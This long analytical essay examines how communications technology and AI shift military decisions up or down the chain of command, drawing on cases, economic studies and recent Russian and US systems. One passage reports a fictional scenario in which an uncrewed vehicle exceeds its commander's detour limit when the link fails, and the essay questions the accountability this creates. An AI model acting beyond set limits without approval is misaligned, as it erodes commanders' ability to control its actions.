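Distrust of machines can also lead to deaths, but the evidence that soldiers reject good advice is weaker than it first appears. Kahn and colleagues classify 44 percent of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice, and 45 percent of the civilians', as algorithm aversion. From this they conclude that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

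Much of that difference seems to come from how Kahn and colleagues counted. They recorded someone as following the AI only if that person switched to its answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the same answer from the AI and sensibly kept it would count as averse. This seems to have happened often. The cadet analysis covers 516 rounds, roughly the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which cadet and AI agreed. If the AI was right in about half of them, the reported figure would mean that cadets rejected good advice almost nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe of people who had scored 77 percent in practice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. A better measure would include only rounds in which the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong.

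They also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected its output. The official investigation contradicts this, since Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Aegis did show that the airliner was climbing. The crew disregarded that information because they were listening to one another and did not look at it, and there is little sign that they distrusted the computer.

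The aftermath of the Patriot shootdowns is a clearer example of the risk of distrust, although here an institution withdrew its trust. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley observed that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain that permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule was never tested. As of 2017, similar restrictions were still in force.

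## Why do better communications pull decisions up the chain of command?

The rule that stopped Patriot crews from firing without the Air Force's permission moved the decision to fire to a higher level of the chain of command. The Air Force could impose the rule because it could talk to the crews. A commander whose orders took a week to arrive would have had to leave the decision to the soldiers on the spot.

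A superior who wants to intervene has to find out what is happening, get an order to the unit in time, and put other work aside. Slow communications make the first two nearly impossible. They also protect the superior, since few people blame a general for a mistake the general could not have known about. Live video and a radio link make both easy and remove that protection. If a strike kills a family while the general is watching on a screen, people will ask why the general let it go ahead, even if the general had nothing useful to add. The general's other work matters as much as before, but neglecting it attracts less attention, because nobody holds an inquiry when a general doesn't have time to write a plan.

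Subordinates have their own reasons to pass decisions up. A captain who could have reached a colonel in seconds but decided alone may take all the blame if things go wrong, while asking first spreads it. Decisions can therefore move up the chain even when no senior officer wants to interfere.

### From the telegraph to the helicopter

During the Crimean War of 1853–56, generals in England used the telegraph to send daily plans to the front, as the American defence analyst Peter Singer recounts in *Tactical Generals* (2009). Hitler used radio to send detailed orders to individual units on the Eastern Front, bypassing the German army's command staff. In 1975, during the attempt to rescue the American cargo ship Mayaguez, the commander on the scene received so many orders and so much advice from Washington that he turned his radios off.

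Radio did not always pull decisions up the chain of command. Hitler relied on it for his orders, but the German army also relied on it for its decentralised doctrine. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces mission command, in which the superior sets the aim and the subordinate chooses the method, to Prussian generals of the 19th century. Armies had begun to move too fast, over too great a distance, for one person to direct a battle. The German army kept this style between the world wars while adopting radio to share information and coordinate units.

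Good communications made a subordinate's freedom less secure. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, compare two fast advances. The German 7th Panzer Division made its own decisions in France in 1940, when higher headquarters lacked the technology to control it in detail. The US 1st Marine Division also had considerable freedom on its way into Iraq in 2003, but its entire chain of command was watching from afar and could have taken over. The Marines had that freedom because their superiors chose not to intervene, and superiors can reverse that choice in the middle of a battle.

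American command practice in Vietnam was far from Army doctrine. The doctrine of the time called for "prompt action, decentralization, and a high degree of individual initiative", according to an article on RallyPoint (2016), a social network for soldiers and veterans. Van Creveld (1987), in *Command in War*, a history of command from ancient Greece onwards, writes that a company commander in a firefight might have the battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, the brigade commander in another above that, and the division commander higher still. Each could see part of the fight and wanted the company commander to explain the rest by radio, so he had to spend time briefing his superiors while under fire.

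Van Creveld concluded from cases like this that an army lacking the information it needs can either try to gather and process more, or organise itself so that its parts manage with less. He favoured the second, partly because headquarters that gather more information also ask the troops more questions.

### Live video and the tactical general

The helicopters had to be near the battle, but by the 2000s the Predator, an uncrewed aircraft with a camera, was sending live video to headquarters on other continents. Singer tells of a four-star general who spent two hours watching such video of a compound where two insurgent leaders were meeting. The general saw armed men coming and going, concluded that any civilians inside must know what the place was for, ordered a strike, and chose the size of the bomb. He told the story with pride. He would have to answer for any civilian deaths, so he thought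 he should make sure himself that the strike went as he wanted.

Singer calls such officers "tactical generals". The term reverses "strategic corporal", Marine general Charles Krulak's phrase for junior soldiers whose firepower can affect a whole war. Singer's interviews contain many examples. During one battle in Iraq, four generals told a battalion commander where to place his units. In another case, a special forces captain was hunting an escaped insurgent while a brigadier general four levels above him watched by Predator drone from Baghdad and radioed orders on where to place individual soldiers.

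The view from above can badly mislead commanders. In Operation Anaconda, a 2002 battle in Afghanistan, American commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and mistook them for Americans because the plan placed Americans there. The crew of the Vincennes had made a similar error. Major Louis Bello, who coordinated fire support in Anaconda, said the video led commanders to neglect whatever it did not show, which was often more important.

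Maps can mislead in the same way. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, General Tommy Franks followed his army on Blue Force Tracker, an electronic map of American units and known Iraqi ones. Several units appeared to have no enemy nearby, so he concluded that they were idle and berated the commander of his land forces. The units were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against groups of irregulars too small to have their own symbols on the map.

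Video also leads more superiors to get involved. Anaconda's ground commander, Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, recalled that staffs from Tampa to the Pentagon could watch the Predator feeds and felt able to intervene. They called his staff during the fighting with suggestions, and some wanted details for their own generals' morning briefings. Three senior commanders gave a Marine officer in Afghanistan incompatible orders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third to do nothing beyond patrolling within five miles of his base. He took the town. As a veteran of the 1991 Gulf War, he was confident enough to risk his career on choosing the right order.

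Singer relied heavily on interviews with frustrated subordinates, many of them unnamed. Their accounts are good evidence that senior officers intervened in small matters and that video and digital maps made this possible. But the accounts do not reliably show how often officers intervened or whether operations went worse as a result, since an officer whom a general saved from a mistake has less reason to tell an interviewer about it.

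Formal rules can pull decisions up the chain of command, just as a meddling general can. Simonetti and Tripodi write that in Afghanistan the commander of the whole theatre often held the authority to approve a target, even when a squad or platoon was carrying out the operation. They worry that a commander who can reach nearly every unit will stop guiding the team like a coach and start moving each piece like a chess player.

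### What happens in firms

Military cases show that centralisation can follow from better communications, but too much else changed between 1853 and 2003 to isolate the effect of communications. Economists have looked for the pattern in businesses, where they can compare hundreds of organisations. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; final version in *Management Science*, 2014) begins with two jobs that technology has changed in opposite ways. A century ago, ambassadors could decide even matters of war and peace because they could not easily consult their governments, but today they rarely make major decisions. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once required a physician. Bloom and colleagues attribute the difference to technology that mainly made communication easier for ambassadors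 and information easier to access for nurses.

Their model, which simplifies one that Luis Garicano published in 2000, treats a hierarchy as a way to limit how much people have to learn. Workers face both common and rare kinds of problem. They can learn to solve a problem in advance or pass it up to a manager when it occurs. Learning to solve every kind would cost *a*, so learning a share *z* of them, starting with the most common, costs *az*. Each question takes an amount *h* of a manager's time. Workers handle a proportion *F(z)* of cases themselves and pass up the rest, so one manager can support 1 / [*h*(1 − *F(z)*)] workers.

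The firm has to choose *z*. It does best where the cost of learning slightly more equals the manager's time that this would save:

*a = h × f(z) × m*

Here *f(z)* is how often the next problem on the list comes up, and *m* is the cost of a unit of a manager's time, including the manager's own training. If communication gets cheaper, *h* falls and teaching workers the rarer problems is no longer worth the cost, so they know less and ask for help more often. If information gets cheaper, *a* falls and it becomes worthwhile to let workers handle more problems themselves.

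In the following invented numerical example, *m* is 1 and problems become steadily rarer along the list, so that *f(z)* = 2(1 − *z*).

| | *a* | *h* | Kinds of problem workers can handle | Cases they pass up | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow communication | 0.2 | 0.5 | 80% | 4% | 50 |
| Fast communication | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 25% | 20 |
| Fast communication and cheap information | 0.1 | 0.2 | 75% | 6% | 80 |

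In the example, faster communication cuts the time per question by more than half, but workers ask six times as many questions, so each manager can support only 20 workers instead of 50. In the general model, the number of workers per manager could also rise. A better link can therefore leave a superior busier than before, as happened to the general who spent two hours on one compound.

#### The data

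In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at manufacturing firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. They asked how much a manager could invest without permission from head office, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and divided the tasks. Bloom and colleagues matched the answers to a commercial database of the firms' software, which left about 1,000 firms in the United States and seven European countries.

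They treated two kinds of software as information tools. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) gives plant managers current data on production, orders, stocks and staff, and computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) helps workers solve production problems. They used intranets, which are private data links between a firm's sites, as their measure of easy communication.

Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP than in similar firms without it, and about 0.19 less in firms with an intranet than in similar firms without one. If autonomy scores follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move a manager from the middle of the ranking up to roughly the 57th percentile or down to the 43rd. CAD/CAM was associated with more autonomy for workers and with managers who supervised more people. Intranets were associated with less autonomy for workers as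 well, but that result was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

Bloom and colleagues also estimated the effect of increasing the use of each tool by 60 percent, the size of the gap between Europe and the United States in computing and communications equipment per hour worked.

| Tool | Change that goes with a 60 percent increase in use |
|---|---|
| ERP | Plant managers' autonomy rises by 0.038 standard deviations |
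| Intranet | Plant managers' autonomy falls by 0.040 standard deviations; workers' autonomy falls by 0.8 percent |
| CAD/CAM | Workers' autonomy rises by 1.6 percent; number of people reporting to the plant manager rises by 0.4 percent |

The researchers call the ERP effect substantial because it is as large as the effect of a 38 percent rise in the share of employees with degrees, but it is still a small shift in who makes decisions.

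The opposite signs for ERP and intranets count against two other explanations. Both tools should have given plant managers more freedom if they mattered because they helped sites coordinate, and less if they mattered because they let head office see what managers were doing. The figures also barely changed when Bloom and colleagues accounted for managers' bonuses.

A correlation could still arise because centralised firms are more likely to buy intranets. To test this, Bloom and colleagues used two influences on technology that should be unrelated to a firm's management style. One was distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP company is based, since firms further away were less likely to adopt ERP. The other was the price of data lines, which differed between countries because of regulation. Both tests found effects in the same direction as the main results, but larger.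 The researchers concede that the tests were less powerful than they would have liked, especially for intranets.

#### How far this carries over to armies

The mechanism fits armies reasonably well. A lieutenant can use a radio to ask about an unusual target, but has less need to ask with a good map and a drone. But the effect sizes found in companies do not apply to armies. A plant manager who waits a day for permission to hire someone loses little, while a Patriot crew may have only a minute to decide. Enemies can also jam military data links, a threat factories do not face from competitors. In the model, decisions move up because workers ask for help, whereas Singer's generals stepped in unasked.

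Armies and firms also have different incentives. Head office wants profit, and the model assumes that it will leave a decision with the plant if that is cheaper. A general's career may suffer more from one notorious strike than from a hundred slow decisions. This gives armies a reason to centralise that the firms in the study mostly lacked, so better communications could well centralise decisions more in armies than in firms.

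The study's distinction between tools is also hard to apply to military software. A system like Maven gives a junior officer a detailed picture and sends the same picture to headquarters. Bloom and colleagues expected no clear effect from tools that lower both costs at once, and they found none for the number of computers per employee. Whether such a system centralises decisions would then depend largely on who is allowed to act on what it displays.

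### Drone video in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, drones carry video cameras over much of the front. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's drone forces, said that drones carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. Officers elsewhere can therefore watch much of the fighting as it happens.

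For years many Russian units used Discord, a chat service for video gamers, to stream drone video, exchange target data and coordinate attacks by voice in real time. An officer watching a stream could speak to the drone team through the same application, with no special equipment. A commander can use such a system to direct a small unit from a distance, but neighbouring teams can just as easily use it to help each other without involving headquarters.

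Russia's Glaz/Groza software works mostly in that second way. A drone operator marks a target with one click, and a tablet calculates the firing data. A fire direction officer then sends the data to the guns, and the operator corrects the aim from the video. CSIS reports that this has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. The link runs sideways, from drone to gun, and requires no senior officer. However, a newer part of the software centralises some planning. Drone units, which had been competing for radio frequencies and jamming one another, can now reserve frequencies and plan flights in a shared system.

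Video can also give superiors more control after the event. In 2025 Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, ordered a central database of drone strikes. The system links each operator's footage to a personal identification number, which makes results harder to inflate and lets instructors track whether each pilot is improving. According to research discussed by Bloom and colleagues, better measurement of results tends to encourage delegation, because a superior can reward good outcomes without dictating methods, while closer monitoring of how people work tends to discourage it. For instance, firms that used on-board computers to check how carefully lorry drivers drove delegated less. The Russian database records both the result and the flight that led to it, so it could support either more delegation or less.

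Ukraine's experience early in the war is evidence against the idea that modern communications always centralise decisions. Ukrainian forces had to conduct hundreds of missions along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres, and central orders alone could not contain the Russian advance. As Bondar (2025) writes in *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield*, the leadership gave small units and junior officers wide authority to decide, which let them respond quickly. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* cites Ukrainian and foreign observers who credited this style with much of Ukraine's tactical advantage over a Russian army that prescribed methods in detail. However, the observers were describing a period of rapid movement. Once a front stabilises, headquarters have more time to watch and more reason to think they understand what they see.

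### Svod

Russia's main new command system is Svod, which collects satellite data, drone video and intelligence reports into a shared map for units at the front. Belousov announced it in August 2025. Its predecessor was meant to link everything from armoured vehicles to radios in one network, and required the army to re-equip almost all of them. In *Эксперт Леонков* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, the analyst Alexei Leonkov compared the idea behind that earlier system to a computer strategy game, in which a player sees every unit on a map and moves it with a mouse click. The system would have suited Simonetti and Tripodi's chess player, but it was too complex for the battlefield and never became a working tool for the infantry.

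Svod is a more modest system. The NATO Command and Control Centre of Excellence, a research body that does not speak for NATO, describes it in *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration* as a tactical tool comparable to Ukraine's Delta. The centre thinks Svod mainly filters data and ranks targets automatically, despite the talk of AI. *Russia's Defense Ministry Expands AI and SVOD Adoption* (Khomyakov, 2026) reports that all six Russian force groupings had used its services by November 2026, and that the defence ministry planned to add users and extend it to more levels of command. Both commanders and ordinary soldiers can use it.

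Foreign analysts disagree somewhat about what this means for junior officers. *The Autonomous Conductor*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes Svod as less centralised than the joint networks Western countries have tried to build, and as an attempt to speed up decisions at lower levels of command. It gives Russian officers' failure to make timely decisions in individual engagements as one motive. United24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*, a Ukrainian report on a Forbes analysis, adds rigid command from the top and a shortage of experienced junior officers after the army's rapid expansion.

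A shortage of good lieutenants can lead to opposite solutions. Better information may help an inexperienced officer decide, as it helped the nurses. But the same information on a general's screen lets the general decide instead, and a general who doubts the lieutenant will be tempted to. Коммерсантъ's *Артиллерию добавили в чат* (2026) reports on the Russian ground forces' plan to join reconnaissance, command and fire in one system. A Russian expert quoted in it thought the weak point could be local commanders' ability to decide quickly and pass on the order to fire. This implies that local commanders still make the decision, but it also gives commanders in Moscow a reason to take it from them.

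Claims about Svod's performance come mostly from people with an interest in praising it. Major General Konstantin Nechaev, who commands the "Centre" grouping, told Belousov in July 2026 that ten months of use had made automated fire possible and that units spoke only positively of the system, as Российская газета reported in *Минобороны РФ* (2026). Nechaev was reporting to his minister, so he was unlikely to criticize it.

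China's case is much less clear. Simonetti and Tripodi write that China wants AI to turn large stores of intelligence into a common picture of the battlefield and so speed up decisions. Leaders who distrusted their junior officers could use that picture to bypass them, but an army would want it even if it trusted them. The stated aim therefore does not show that China sees AI as a remedy for distrust.

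### What centralisation costs and what it is for

The most obvious problem is that these decisions take up a superior's time. While Singer's general was doing work that armies normally give to junior officers, nobody else could do his, because the captains and majors he had bypassed had no authority to settle questions of strategy.

Waiting for approval also takes time that the enemy may not allow. An Air Force officer in the Middle East told Singer about information that could have saved lives but "sat in someone's e-mail queue for six hours". Faster links would not have helped, because the message had already arrived and was waiting for someone to deal with it. The invented figures in the table above also illustrate that when communication is easy, the scarce resource is the attention of the people at the top.

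Centralised command also fails when communications fail. NATO's centre expects Svod to lose much of its value under heavy jamming if it relies on central servers, satellite links or large volumes of data. Communications can fail even without enemy action. When Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, they disrupted their own army's improvised command networks, and units had to find ways around the ban. A unit used to making its own decisions can carry on through such an interruption, while one used to asking for them may stop.

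That habit forms slowly and may be the most lasting harm. A former Predator squadron commander told Singer that he worried less about the general who steps in successfully than about the lieutenant who watches. The lieutenant learns that people in the rear know better, and may later become a general who has never had to make such decisions.

There are also good arguments for close control. Singer concedes that nobody knows a commander's intentions better than the commander, and that subordinates have lost battles by misreading them. A general following events can also change a plan that is out of date. Elected leaders have their own reason to want control, because a single strike can widen a war or break an alliance, and a corporal can now call in firepower that a colonel once directed. But Singer cites President Lyndon Johnson's attempts to influence air operations in Vietnam as a warning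 of what politicians might do with live video.

Higher headquarters may also know things the unit does not. Better communications might have saved the crew of the British Tornado, since the Patriot battery that shot it down was largely cut off from its battalion. The battery needed the battalion's information, but it could have received that and still decided for itself whether to fire. Units can get much of the benefit of a good link without moving engagement authority up the chain.

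The case for moving decisions up the chain of command is strongest for planned strikes, where there is time to think. A theatre headquarters can have lawyers and intelligence analysts examine a target, and can refuse a strike that an angry platoon under fire would order. Simonetti and Tripodi connect the appeal of distant control partly with a Western wish to avoid killing soldiers and civilians. The general with the Predator video spent two hours on one compound, whereas at the pace the US Army hoped to reach with Maven, reviewers would have 72 seconds.

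But distance does not guarantee this kind of care. The task force commander who approved the Vincennes' engagement was on another ship but relied on the cruiser's mistaken reports.

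## Can AI push decisions down to junior leaders instead?

Part of a headquarters' power comes from its staff. A colonel could plan a river crossing with help from intelligence, engineering and supply officers, while a lieutenant had only a map and a sergeant. Software can narrow that gap. If a tablet can identify vehicles in drone video and compare three routes, a platoon has some of the analysis it used to need from headquarters.

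### What a small unit could do alone

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, describes the headquarters of a Western battlegroup as ten to fifteen officers and soldiers at folding tables, each advising the commander on one speciality. Some of their work is already partly automated. In *Gedanken zum Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz beim militärischen Führen und Entscheiden*, an essay from the German armed forces' staff college, Bock and Schmarsow describe a tool that uses terrain data and the expected direction of an enemy attack to map possible firing positions. They also expect image recognition to take over identifying enemy vehicles, which soldiers now have to learn and keep relearning as new types appear. Such tools don't yet share data, so someone has to transfer results between them by hand.

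A unit that can do its own analysis also depends less on its radio. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, points out that China and Russia have well-equipped forces for jamming signals and locating transmitters so that artillery can hit them. Jamming would leave junior leaders to act on their own, and a headquarters that transmits constantly gives away its position. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, write that the war in Ukraine has shown that large staffs make headquarters vulnerable. They think software agents could replace many support personnel, but not senior advisers. Bock and Schmarsow add that a commander who issues orders over a digital network no longer has to gather subordinate leaders in one place.

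Small units can also decide faster. Johnson draws on John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Boyd held that the cycle takes longer at each higher level of an organisation because each level has more to control. An army that wants to act before its enemy therefore has a reason to let its lowest levels decide.

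The case for pushing decisions down to junior leaders is serious, because a distant headquarters may be slow, out of contact or destroyed, and a platoon with good software could carry on. The main practical objection is that the platoon leader would have to fight, judge whether the software's predictions are reliable, and decide when someone should readjust it. Johnson thinks this burden will probably be too great. He leaves open whether AI will empower junior leaders or the "tactical generals" who direct them from afar.

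### Condensing reports and distilling guidance

Matei, a communication professor at Purdue University, and Reed, a US Army intelligence warrant officer, try to reduce that burden. They start from research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, who found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. A junior leader should therefore receive less but better-chosen information.

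Their proposal has two steps. In the first, condensation, software turns drone video, reports and other raw material into structured databases that record, for example, which people, places and vehicles are connected. In the second, distillation, software searches those databases for answers to a short list of questions the commander considers critical, and sends a brief message. Instead of 40 reports about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander would learn that the main supply route is compromised and that the software recommends a particular alternative within four hours.

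Matei and Reed use a French design to show how this might work. The commander and staff choose three to five critical questions. Simple matters, such as damage to a bridge, trigger automatic alerts, while people work with the software on harder ones, such as a change in the enemy's posture. Everything appears on one dashboard, where staff can check the evidence and adjust the alerts.

If this works, junior leaders would spend less time reading reports and need to ask for guidance less often. But whoever controls how the reports are condensed also gains power. The battalion commander in the example doesn't see that half of the 40 reports are a day old, or that light vehicles could still cross one of the bridges. The commander may choose any route, but the people who wrote the questions and set the alert thresholds have largely determined which one looks sensible. Johnson cites the AI researcher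 Stuart Russell, who similarly argues that software has "power" over people's "cognitive intake" when it selects what they see without disclosing what it left out.

Matei and Reed build this inequality into the design. "Tactical teams see only the information that enables rapid initiative within intent", they write, while higher headquarters can see everything. They call this asymmetry the core characteristic that distinguishes mission command from other styles. That is doubtful, because a general who prescribed every movement would also want detailed reports coming up and short orders going down. Bloom and colleagues' study of businesses gives another reason for doubt. Plant managers had more autonomy where software gave them more information about their own plant, whereas a distilled recommendation gives a junior leader an answer without the means to work out a different one.

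Matei and Reed do warn that senior leaders with a clear view of the battlefield may micromanage every tactical decision. They also cite a warning by Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke that trusting AI systems too much could leave them effectively commanding human teams. Their answer is careful design, which would be more convincing if the battalion commander could open the 40 reports and add questions to the list.

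The evidence for the proposal is thin. The article opens with a Ukrainian captain who requests a strike after reading an uncluttered display, but the scene is fictional. The closest measurement comes from a simulation by systems-engineering students at West Point, in which AI decision aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing by 30 percent, from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. The result doesn't show who made the decision or whether it was right. Matei and Reed also suggest measuring trust by how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations, but automation bias would raise that number just as much as well-founded trust would.

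### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) make a more general argument from economics in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape under a net is a rocket launcher. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and when a good gets cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable, as cheap bread raises demand for butter. So Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make human judgement more important in war.

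AI can move decisions up or down the chain of command, depending on whether anyone can make the judgement in advance. If a commander can define exactly when to act, one judgement at the top can cover thousands of cases, and machines or soldiers apply it. If cases differ in ways nobody can list beforehand, each prediction needs a fresh judgement from someone who knows the situation, so decisions tend to spread through the organisation. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead directly to a treatment, but the treatment of diabetes or depression depends on the patient.

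A crude calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose software estimates the probability *p* that a lorry is carrying rockets. Hitting a real rocket carrier is worth *V*, and hitting anything else costs *C*. A strike is worthwhile on these terms if

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*)

The software supplies *p*, but people have to supply *V* and *C*. If headquarters considers a mistake four times as bad as a success is good, the threshold is 80 percent, and every unit can apply it. Now suppose a lieutenant knows that refugees began using the road this morning, which makes a mistake 19 times as bad. The threshold should be 95 percent. A lorry that the software rates at 90 percent passes the headquarters' test and fails the lieutenant's. The lieutenant's knowledge makes a difference only if the lieutenant may change the threshold or refuse the strike. (The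 law of war does not reduce to a sum like this, but software that flags targets needs a threshold of some kind.)

The number of predictions also affects who decides. A headquarters that receives ten a day can weigh each one. If it receives a thousand, it has to write a general rule, add staff or let other people judge. When AI makes predictions easy to produce, a headquarters therefore finds it harder to keep deciding every case itself, but it could still choose any of these three alternatives.

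Goldfarb and Lindsay expect war to favour spreading judgement among more people, because military data are often poor and military aims disputed. They think full automation suits logistics and administration best. In their view, even junior personnel will have to understand local politics, assess the data behind a prediction and reprogram systems when something unforeseen happens. They argue from economic theory and military history, and do not measure whether decisions moved up or down the ranks in units that adopted AI. In a later article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they add that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war.

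The argument is also incomplete, because even if judgement becomes more valuable, an army may reserve decisions for the officers whose judgement it values most. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves observe that the earlier growth in surveillance data produced larger headquarters as well as better-educated personnel. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) similarly predicts that armed forces adopting AI will also adopt more institutionalised processes and may end up with unmanageable administrative complexity, which would make it harder for junior leaders to use their initiative.

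### Engineers inside the headquarters

Anthony King, a British professor who studies armed forces, interviewed 123 insiders in the United States, Britain and Israel for *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), according to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026). He concludes that AI helps armed forces combine large amounts of data, plan faster, conduct cyber operations and find targets more quickly and deeper behind the front, but will not replace commanders or automate war.

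King also found that armies lack the people needed to make AI work. The University of Exeter's account of his book launch describes civilian technicians who have deployed into operational headquarters and work for commanders alongside military staff. Accounts of decisions moving up or down the chain of command usually leave out these technicians, who hold no rank in it but can change which targets a commander sees by adjusting a model.

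It also weakens the case for the self-sufficient platoon. A platoon cut off by jamming may notice that an algorithm is performing badly, as soldiers did in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, but it can't call developers to fix it. If AI needs constant attention from engineers, it will work best where the engineers are, and so far King has found them in headquarters.

At the launch, the panellist Simona Soare questioned whether AI would stay in a supporting role. Drawing on her experiments and simulations with armed forces, she suggested that it might soon filter data so thoroughly that it frames, and perhaps determines, how a commander thinks. Her objection is compatible with King's finding, because a human can remain in command while software controls what information that human considers. King's interviews are good evidence of how headquarters have reorganised, but weaker evidence of whether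 commanders still think independently, since few people can report reliably on what their software never showed them.

### Treating machines as subordinates

Another proposal would give junior leaders machines to command. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful human control, which they understand as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, fits badly with war because it often depends on a continuous link, which an enemy can jam. They would have a commander give a machine a purpose and limits and leave the method to the machine, much as commanders do with subordinates under mission command. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who used it for instructions that people fix in advance, like a patient's advance directive about medical care.

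They illustrate the idea with a fictional mission. A commander under fire has to evacuate an unconscious soldier, but aircraft cannot reach the unit. An uncrewed ground vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses the one that balances speed and cover. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, to report if the risk of detection rises above a set level, and to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey.

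The vehicle slows to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent and stays within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the link returns, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, which in mission command means acting independently within the superior's intent. They conclude that five of six principles of mission command can apply to machines, some in a limited form. The exception is mutual trust, because a commander can develop confidence in a machine that has proved reliable, but the machine cannot trust the commander in return. They think one-way confidence may be enough for the mission in their story, provided the machine is reliable and humans keep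 oversight.

The missing trust matters more than the paper allows. Under mission command, a superior tolerates a subordinate's departure from orders partly because both know that the subordinate understands the purpose and will have to answer for the choice. The vehicle can't be held accountable in this way. The story is also written so that the detour succeeds. If the soldier had died on the longer route, an inquiry would have asked who decided to exceed the limit, and the answer would have been the software, acting on permissions that the commander may not have fully understood. A mistaken strike would also be harder to forgive than a detour.

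The proposal could still strengthen junior leaders, because a lieutenant who can send machines on separate tasks without steering them commands more forces. But the vehicle chose the detour, a decision a human driver would once have made. Delegating to machines can therefore give a junior leader more forces while taking decisions away from the soldiers below.

### Permission and equipment

All these proposals concern technical means, but a superior can grant or withdraw formal delegation without changing any equipment. After the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, for instance, Patriot crews lost the right to fire on their own judgement, though they kept their missiles and radars.

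An American policy change is an example of formal delegation on its own. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that eased limits on airstrikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Hegseth confirmed the report.

Under the earlier process, commanders needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, for drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, and one objection could halt a strike, according to a leaked 2013 study cited by CBS News. They also had to confirm the target's identity with two independent forms of intelligence. The Biden administration used similar policies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* reports that under the new rules commanders no longer needed case-by-case approval from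 Washington. An official said the change was partly a response to military leaders' complaints that White House involvement had made responses too slow, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). Another official told CBS News that the faster process carried a higher risk of flawed decisions and civilian casualties.

This decentralised authority, but only to levels well above the junior leader. Air Force Times reported that the authority went to high-ranking officers and covered targets that already had an official terrorist designation. Dan Lamothe of The Washington Post quoted an official who referred more loosely to "battlefield commanders". A captain would normally receive the authority only through further orders. Just Security explains that combatant commands usually set out detailed rules for using force, including how lower-level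 commanders can ask for more authority.

None of these reports attributes the change to AI or better equipment. It was a return to the policy of Trump's first term, and the Biden rules it replaced closely resembled those of Obama's second term, according to a senior defence official quoted by CBS News. Presidents loosened, tightened and again loosened control over about a decade in which sensors and data links kept improving, so better technology alone cannot explain the changes.

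### How two armies describe the change

Under US Army doctrine, commanders are already meant to empower subordinates to make decisions. This approach, called mission command, is based on seven principles, including mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, argue that AI adds to this approach without replacing it. Jensen is a military scholar and reserve officer, and Kwon is a major general on the Army staff, though both write in a personal capacity. They imagine a company commander in 2028 who receives options from algorithms and passes orders to platoon leaders, who refine the orders. Soldiers would also explain their intent to swarms of machines, which would need a shared stock of examples to interpret it.

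Jensen and Kwon summarise mission-type orders as "centralized planning, decentralized execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* calls this formula almost empty, since even Russia's detailed style of command leaves execution to subordinates. Its stricter reading is that only the intent should come from above. The difference matters for AI because an algorithm at headquarters could write a complete plan for every platoon and still fit the formula by leaving the platoons to execute it. Jensen and Kwon also mention that the Army is shifting its main fighting unit from the brigade to the division, the next echelon, or level of command, up.

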